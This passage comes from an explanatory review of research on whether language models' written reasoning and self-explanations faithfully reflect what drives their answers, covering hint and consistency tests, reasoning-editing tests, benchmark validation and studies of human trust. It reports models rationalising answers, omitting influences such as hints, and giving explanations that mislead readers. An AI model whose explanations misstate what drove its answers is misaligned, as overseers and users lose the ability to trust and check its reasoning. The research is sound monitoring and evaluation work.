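| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

The last figure is two pairs. A much larger thinking budget raised the rate slightly, apparently because the model began inventing reasons on questions about obscure facts instead of declining to answer. The smallest rates are also hard to interpret because the researchers estimate that about 2% of their pairs, or roughly 97, are still ambiguous. DeepSeek R1's 0.37% is 18 pairs, and ambiguous questions could account for some of them.

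A flagged pair shows that the model did not apply one stable rule to both questions, so at least one of the texts did not describe what decided the answer. It does not show which text was wrong or what decided the answer instead. One possibility is that the model leaned towards "no" first and then produced arguments for it. Another is that the wording of a question affects which facts the model retrieves, and the model does reach its answer from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because they could detect some of the leaning inside the models before any reasoning began. But for the typical model, about half of the flagged pairs involved only changes in the stated facts, such as two release dates for one film, which differences in retrieval could explain. They cannot explain the roughly 18% of pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument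 changed, as it did for the salt flat.

A model can pass this test even when its written reasoning is unfaithful. Suppose it always picks the more famous of two cities as the larger and then writes down population figures to match. Its answers will be consistent, "yes" with the cities in one order and "no" in the other, even though the figures did not influence them. The test detects only influences that depend on how the question is phrased. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore describe the consistency they measure as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

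### Editing the reasoning

A more direct approach is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer follows. Researchers at Anthropic introduced four such edits in 2023, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, describe them as follows:

| Test | Edit | Expected if the answer depends on the reasoning |
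|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the text short and ask for the answer | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Put an error into one step and let the model write the rest again | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replace the text with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model write the rest again | The answer stays the same |

Paraphrasing tests whether the answer depends on the text's meaning rather than its exact wording. The other three test whether the answer depends on the text at all. Sun and colleagues score each edit by how much it lowers the probability of the original answer, so a drop from 90% to 60% scores 0.3 even if the answer does not change.

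Anthropic's 2023 paper *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning* found that results varied between tasks and that larger models generally had less faithful reasoning. But a larger model may simply be able to answer more questions without written reasoning, and its text could still describe a correct method that it also follows internally.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 more recent models. On school-level mathematics problems, a deletion changed the answer 88% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini and 9% of the time for GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, a deletion changed its answer 0.1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's on the film reviews decorative.

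One of Basu and Chakraborty's examples suggests that a model can score low because its steps repeat one another, even if they influenced the answer. The review reads "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote several steps that made the same point, such as that "slow" is a criticism and that the tone is critical. Deleting any one step leaves that point in the others. Similarly, the credit model would still refuse the applicant with all four factors after the delinquency was corrected, because other sufficient reasons remain. Basu and Chakraborty also wrote reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and tested three of the low-scoring models on them. Deletions changed the answer 28 to 35% of the time, compared with 3 to 18% for reviews with a single signal, so the score depends partly on how repetitive the steps are.

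The pattern is stronger in Kimi-K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI. It solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written reasoning and 2% without, so it needed the writing. Yet deleting one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time, and a single sentence alone restored the answer in 91% of cases. Either the steps duplicated one another or the model inferred what was missing.

If the answer stays the same after an edit, the model could therefore do without those words, but it may still have used them when they were there. If the answer changes, it depended on the text, but the text could still be the argument against fish. The edit itself can also disturb the model, since a string of dots in place of reasoning is as unusual an input as a credit file with no overdue accounts and $3,000 overdue.

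Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores of o4-mini and R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. This part of their argument is weak because they placed Grok-4 among the models without such training based on its behaviour, as its developer, xAI, has not said how it trained the model. Grok-4's behaviour therefore cannot also count as evidence about the effect of that training.

### When the task needs written steps

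Many researchers think these tests are too strict. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* calls complete faithfulness in every situation a very high standard that most safety analyses may not need. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning. An overseer can then learn a great deal from what the model had to write down, even if the text doesn't describe every influence on the model.

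The hint test is a poor guide to this kind of use because taking a hint requires almost no work. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a forum summary of Anthropic's study, points out that a model can notice a hint and copy it without writing any steps. The commenter hopes that reasoning will be faithful on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing, such as making a long plan. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions did not require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing what it was doing.

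This reply seems right about the steps. If Kimi-K2.5 can solve only 2% of problems without writing, an overseer who reads its solutions probably sees much of the reasoning behind its answers. The reply is less convincing about motives and biases. A model might need to write out every step of a loan calculation and still choose a harsher assumption at one step because of the branch manager's note. Making that choice is no harder than copying a hint. The argument also depends on what models cannot yet do without writing, and that limit changes as they improve.

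An assessor can find out which situation applies by asking the model to answer without written reasoning. If accuracy falls sharply, that is a reason to take the written steps seriously. If it doesn't fall, the text may still be accurate, but the model didn't need to put its real working there. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reading the reasoning is better for finding grounds to reject an answer than for certifying that the answer is sound, and this holds in both situations. A visible error is worth acting on whatever its source, but reasoning with no visible errors may still omit what influenced the answer.

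### Scoring the tests against known answers

All of these tests assume that a particular sign, such as a missing mention or an answer that stays the same after an edit, goes with unfaithful reasoning. Researchers can check this assumption if they have texts they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. They usually report the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen faithful text above a randomly chosen unfaithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

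Gur-Arieh and colleagues built such a collection, BonaFide, in 2026. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used the part in which a misleading hint points to a wrong answer and the model's final answer follows the hint. That part has 1,016 chains of thought from ten models, and 87.5% of them are unfaithful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that tests based on editing did worse than guessing, as Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi report in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026).

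Angdembay and colleagues found the same with a different source of answers. *FaithCoT-Bench* is a collection of more than 1,300 chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The table shows how three signals did on 633 of them, including a language model that simply read each text and judged it:

| Signal | All answers | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
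| Deleting steps (a larger effect counts as more faithful) | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| A language model's judgment | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | None | None |

If a larger change in the answer's probability is taken as a sign of faithfulness, deleting steps ranks rationalizations above faithful texts. Among texts with correct answers, deleting a step moved the answer's probability by an average of 0.23 for faithful texts and 0.41 for rationalizations. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a text written to support a fixed answer may no longer support it.

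The last row shows why averages over all answers can mislead. About 69% of the unfaithful texts came with wrong answers, so a test could score fairly well just by detecting mistakes. Among the wrong answers, none of the automatic measures did detectably better than guessing. The language model's judgment still helped, but less than it did for correct answers, even though overseers most need help with wrong ones.

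But the labels may be wrong. The instructions in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) told people to read the question, the reasoning and the answer, and to look for faults in the writing, such as gaps, contradictions and missing steps. The labellers could not see whether the model had used the text, so a fluent rationalization with no gaps could pass as faithful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) doubts for this reason that people can judge faithfulness by reading. Jacovi and Goldberg raised the same objection to human approval in general. The language model's good result has the same weakness, because the model read the same texts as the labellers and may have learned to notice the same faults.

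BonaFide's labels do not depend on anyone's impression in this way, but they concern the planted hint. A text that argues for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint is unfaithful about the hint, because it leaves out the hint's influence. If the answer also depends on the argument, editing the text will change the answer, and the text will count as faithful on the editing test. A test of whether the model used its reasoning could therefore score below 0.5 on these labels even if it measures what it was designed to measure. This probably does not explain the whole result, but it shows that the label and the test have to concern the same claim.

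Jia and colleagues try to cover several claims with one framework. For a question P, a chain of thought C and an answer A, they require three things:

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who reads only the reasoning can predict the answer with little uncertainty;
- completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero, meaning that once the reasoning is known, the question adds almost nothing to the prediction;
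- necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Reasoning that omits a hint should fail on completeness, because someone who also saw the question could predict the answer better than someone who saw only the reasoning. The measures don't require a planted hint. To measure completeness, the researchers block the model's access to the question while it answers and record how much its probabilities shift. To measure necessity, they block access to the reasoning instead. A second set of measures calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each word, then compares the question's share of that sensitivity with the reasoning's share.

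They tested the measures on cases where two models had changed their answers after a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model derived from R1. Qwen3-8B scored as more faithful on the sufficiency and sensitivity measures, as expected, but as less faithful on the necessity measure based on blocking the reasoning.

This result is a useful warning about the blocking measure but only slight support for the others. With only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. The measures were also judged against a hint test, so agreement with it cannot show that they detect anything a hint test would miss.

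Papers can describe the same validation study very differently. In another 2025 study, Zaman and Srivastava edited facts inside models to create matched pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. *CASE* (2026) cites that study as finding that the filler and early-answering tests are among the most reliable, and uses both for that reason. Angdembay and colleagues cite it as finding that prominent tests often fail to beat a random baseline. Both findings can be true, because even the most reliable tests may be weak.

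### Gains on one test that do not carry over

If the editing tests all measured the same quality, a model that improved on one should improve on the rest. Sun and colleagues tested this prediction on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model write several chains of thought for a question, scored them with one test, and trained the model to write more like the highest-scoring ones. Then they applied the other tests to the trained models.

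Training for one editing test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on a set of science questions and in 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, about 36 in each set would have improved by chance. The tests therefore overlap, but in roughly a third of comparisons, training for one did not improve the score on the other. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tests measure related but distinct properties, and that reporting a gain on only one of them can mislead.

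The gains carried over more reliably when the training used a test that edits the model instead of the text. In this test, researchers train the model to unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning, and they count the step as faithful if the answer then changes. Training for this improved scores on other tests in 24 of 30 comparisons on the science questions and 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Those other tests were the four text-editing tests and a fifth that uses Shapley values, without any editing, to check whether the same words of the question drive both the reasoning and the answer.

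Unlearning can disturb a model in ways unrelated to the step, which weakens the case for preferring it as a target. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) ran the test with irrelevant knowledge, and again with the words in scrambled order. Both produced substantial faithfulness scores, although neither was related to the reasoning under test. Researchers who use unlearning should report the score for irrelevant knowledge alongside their main score, since only the difference between the two can be evidence about the reasoning.

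## Testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

Hint tests and edits to a chain of thought examine how a text relates to one answer, but people often want an explanation to help them predict the model's next answer. For example, a loan officer who reads why a credit model refused one applicant should get better at predicting its decision about a similar applicant. Researchers call this property simulatability and can measure it for any explanation that an observer can read.

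### How the test works

1. Give the model a case, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Show an observer the case, the answer and a similar case, but not the explanation. Ask the observer to predict the model's answer to the similar case.
3. Add the explanation and ask again.
4. Run the model on the similar case and check both predictions.

The observer who uses an explanation to predict the model's output can be a person or another language model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives two reasons for testing the observer on a different input from the one explained. An explanation may already contain the model's answer for its own input, and people don't have time to read an explanation for every input.

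Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the two sets of predictions into a score called normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so NSG is 0.30. The same gain from a starting accuracy of 50% would give an NSG of only 0.12. A score of 1 means that every prediction was right with the explanation, and a negative score means that observers did better without it. NSG is a net figure, so if observers made 100 predictions in the first example, the explanation could have corrected 6 of the 20 errors, or corrected 10 and turned 4 correct predictions into errors.

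### Eighteen models explain themselves

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model reads a description of a person and makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The two cases in each pair are records from the same dataset that differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset contains dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as predictors, and the researchers averaged the results across the five. The table shows six of the 18 models.

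| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 0.18 | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |

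Every model's explanations helped predictors, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. The score rose with each increase in model size within the Qwen family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score. Extra reasoning effort made little difference. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user helped predictors more than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

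No explanation could have reached a score of 1, because a model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question is partly unpredictable. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and found that the best possible score was 0.78 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. Both models actually scored about 0.35, so most of the shortfall from 1 has some other cause.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

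The last column of the table shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, which was roughly 5 to 15% of cases across models. Mayne and colleagues call these cases "highly misleading", which is a little strong because they include cases where the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too.

In one example, a car could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving" into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also cited a principle against taking action in the first case. Each model's stated principle applies equally to both versions, so it cannot have determined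 both choices. However, the researchers collected only one answer per question, so this example alone does not show that the choices changed because of gender rather than chance.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in a managerial job earned more than $50,000, and gave her occupation as the main reason. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education. Its first explanation didn't mention race or marital status. The two women differed in both, so we can't tell from this pair which one affected the prediction.

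These examples are not typical of the failures. On the income data, explanations misled predictors more often when education or occupation changed than when race, sex or age did. Average scores ranged from 0.06 on the driving dilemmas to 0.43 on the diabetes data. Gemma 3 12B scored −0.30 on the dilemmas, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations.

### The choice of similar cases and observers

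Even a true explanation can get a negative score. Suppose a credit applicant's only problem is a short history combined with high utilization. The lender explains that it refused because of this combination, and that correcting either factor would have led to approval. An observer who sees only the refusal might predict a refusal every time, while one who takes the explanation as the whole rule would predict a refusal only when both factors are present.

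| Similar cases | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 files with one factor changed | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The 10 files with one or two factors changed | 7 | 6 | −0.33 |

The wider set includes four files in which the applicant corrects one factor but also has a new missed payment or recent credit applications. The model refuses all four. There was no reason for the explanation to mention missed payments or credit applications, so an observer who relied on it alone would predict approval. Someone who guessed that both count against applicants would get all ten cases right, for a score of 1. The score therefore depends on the cases and the observer's prior knowledge as well as the explanation.

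Mayne and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen 3 32B. Its score fell steadily as they raised the maximum number of features that could differ in the similar case from one to three and then to five. They chose a limit of two as a compromise, because changing a single feature cannot test how features combine. They also preferred real records to invented ones. When they tried an earlier method that edits one concept at a time, it produced an impossible record of a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

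When language models act as the predictors, their biases can also distort the result. Without an explanation, the five predictors expected the answer to change in 17 to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. With the explanation, they did so in 12 to 20%. Any text that makes the original answer look well founded may therefore produce some of this gain.

A predictor can also do well by solving the task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's output on samples where half of the classifier's answers were wrong. Always giving the correct answer would have matched the classifier 50% of the time. Given only the task description and class names, the predictors matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they were making many of the same mistakes. Adding explanations changed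 their predictions only slightly. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation simply revealed which label meant "surgeon".

NSG subtracts the predictor's accuracy without an explanation, so the explanation gets no credit for what the predictor could get right by solving the task. An explanation can still score well by leaking the label, so Poché and colleagues recommend also testing a deliberately uninformative explanation that leaks the label, to see whether it scores highest.

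### Could another model have written the explanation?

If any sensible text helps predict a model's answers, a good score is weak evidence that the model's explanations reflect its own reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. Family averages ranged from 0.30 to 0.36 for models' own explanations and from 0.28 to 0.33 for the substitutes. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference in all five families.

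Mayne and colleagues emphasize the advantage of a model's own explanations, but 88 to 95% of the gain in prediction remained when a different model wrote the explanation. Most of the benefit seems to come from a reasonable account of why someone might give that answer, which doesn't require access to the model that gave it.

One pair of cases shows how the remainder can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been at the company for less than three years, while Claude's emphasized her low salary for someone of her age and education. For a similar employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer for the second employee when they read that model's own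 explanation, but none did when they read the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to a hidden chain of thought cannot fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma models wrote none and still had one. But this self-knowledge may not involve a model observing its own processing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses research in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, but had no further advantage in predicting themselves. Since Mayne and colleagues took substitute explanations only from models in other families, they cannot rule out that an explanation from a similar model in the same family would have worked as well. A model might also work out what it would answer in a hypothetical case and report that, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls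 self-simulation. GPT-5.2 could have a stable tendency to treat short tenure as a warning sign, and express the same tendency in its explanation, without inspecting its own processing.

### Is predictive value the same as faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a reasonable goal, but meeting it is neither sufficient for faithfulness nor always necessary.

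An explanation can help someone predict a model's output and still give the wrong cause. In the earlier example, a debt collector's flag always accompanies a delinquency, so an explanation that wrongly gave the flag as the cause would still predict the model's output correctly on every real file. Testing it on similar cases drawn from real records would not expose the mistake, because the flag and the delinquency always appear together in those records. An assessor would have to edit a file so that it contained one without the other.

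In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use an automated investigator that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users, then changes the prompt to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The explanation that the names caused the mistake has therefore passed a direct test, but it doesn't describe the computation that went wrong.

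A faithful explanation may also be too complex to use. A formula with thirty factors and hundreds of interactions could describe a credit model exactly, but it wouldn't help a loan officer who has only a minute to predict the model's decision. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* treats simulatability as a narrower property than faithfulness because the explanation has to be usable by a human reader.

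Information about a network's internals can also be unhelpful because it doesn't connect a feature to the behaviour it causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that describe a model's internal activity and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour.

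Developers can also train models to raise their NSG. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports that, in a safety experiment, training a model's explanations to match its behaviour raised NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. This could make the explanations much more useful, but the training rewards correct predictions whether or not the stated cause is right, so a high score after such training is weaker evidence about causes. A high NSG is evidence that an explanation helps observers predict the model's answers in cases like the ones tested. To support a claim about what produced an answer, an assessor still needs to change the stated cause and check whether the answer changes.

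### When the observers are people

People use explanations for more than prediction. A loan officer may need to predict the model's decisions, notice when one is wrong, and decide how far to rely on the model. Being able to do one of these doesn't guarantee being able to do the others. An officer who had memorized the credit formula could predict every decision but would still miss a reporting error in an applicant's utilization figure, because the formula doesn't show whether the file is correct.

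In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants. They showed some participants how a simple model worked and gave others a black box that behaved identically. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its outputs, but they were no better at following its advice when they should have. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, which the researchers suspect was due to information overload.

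Language models' explanations of their own answers may improve people's predictions only slightly. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people GPT-4's answers to general-knowledge questions and asked them to predict its answers to follow-ups. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% (an NSG of about 0.05), while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Some explanations led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

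Language models in the same study gained far more, about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model judge's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A good NSG from model judges is therefore poor evidence that an explanation will help human readers. People gained six points when the follow-up question added background facts and lost two when GPT-3.5 had written it.

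### Catching the model's errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured whether people reach the right answer themselves. In their first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation.

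In a second study, with 100 students and harder puzzles, the AI answered six of ten puzzles correctly. Students who read an explanation from a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. The differences between groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and these two groups saw answers from different AI systems, so the result is only weak evidence against explanations.

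The third study used written logic questions from the American law school admission test. Its result was quite different. The AI was again right on six of ten questions, and each group had 20 students.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
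| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones. People who saw the explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%, though they still missed more than half of its errors. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the results differ between studies because readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, whereas a description of a visual puzzle is hard to compare with the picture. This is plausible, but the models and the quality of the explanations also differed.

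When people cannot check an answer, an explanation may mostly persuade. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, with AI answers that were right half the time. The reported results imply the following rates of acceptance:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
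|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

An argument in favour of an answer made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation and the full reasoning text produced the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, so Palod and colleagues go too far in concluding that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right from wrong. But the two-sided explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, so it is the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

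### What people prefer

Asking users which explanation they like is much easier than running any of these experiments, but it can give a different result. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same solutions in six formats and inserted an error into some of the solutions.

| Format | Chosen as favourite | Found the faulty step | Saw an error in a correct text |
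|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

Participants liked the plan format most, but those who read a plan missed the faulty step over 40% of the time. Participants most often named the series of smaller problems as the best format for locating errors, but it produced the most false alarms. Plain reasoning was also rated highest for how much people would rely on it, so in this case reliance matched error detection but preference did not.

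The formats differed greatly in how often participants found the faulty step, but the false-alarm rates deserve less weight. Each participant checked each format for errors only once, so a rate of 7.7% could be 2 people out of 26, and 20.8% could be 5 out of 24. The researchers also wrote the errors into the text themselves. Spotting a wrong sum in a visible step doesn't show that a participant would notice when a fluent, correct-looking text leaves out what influenced the model's answer.
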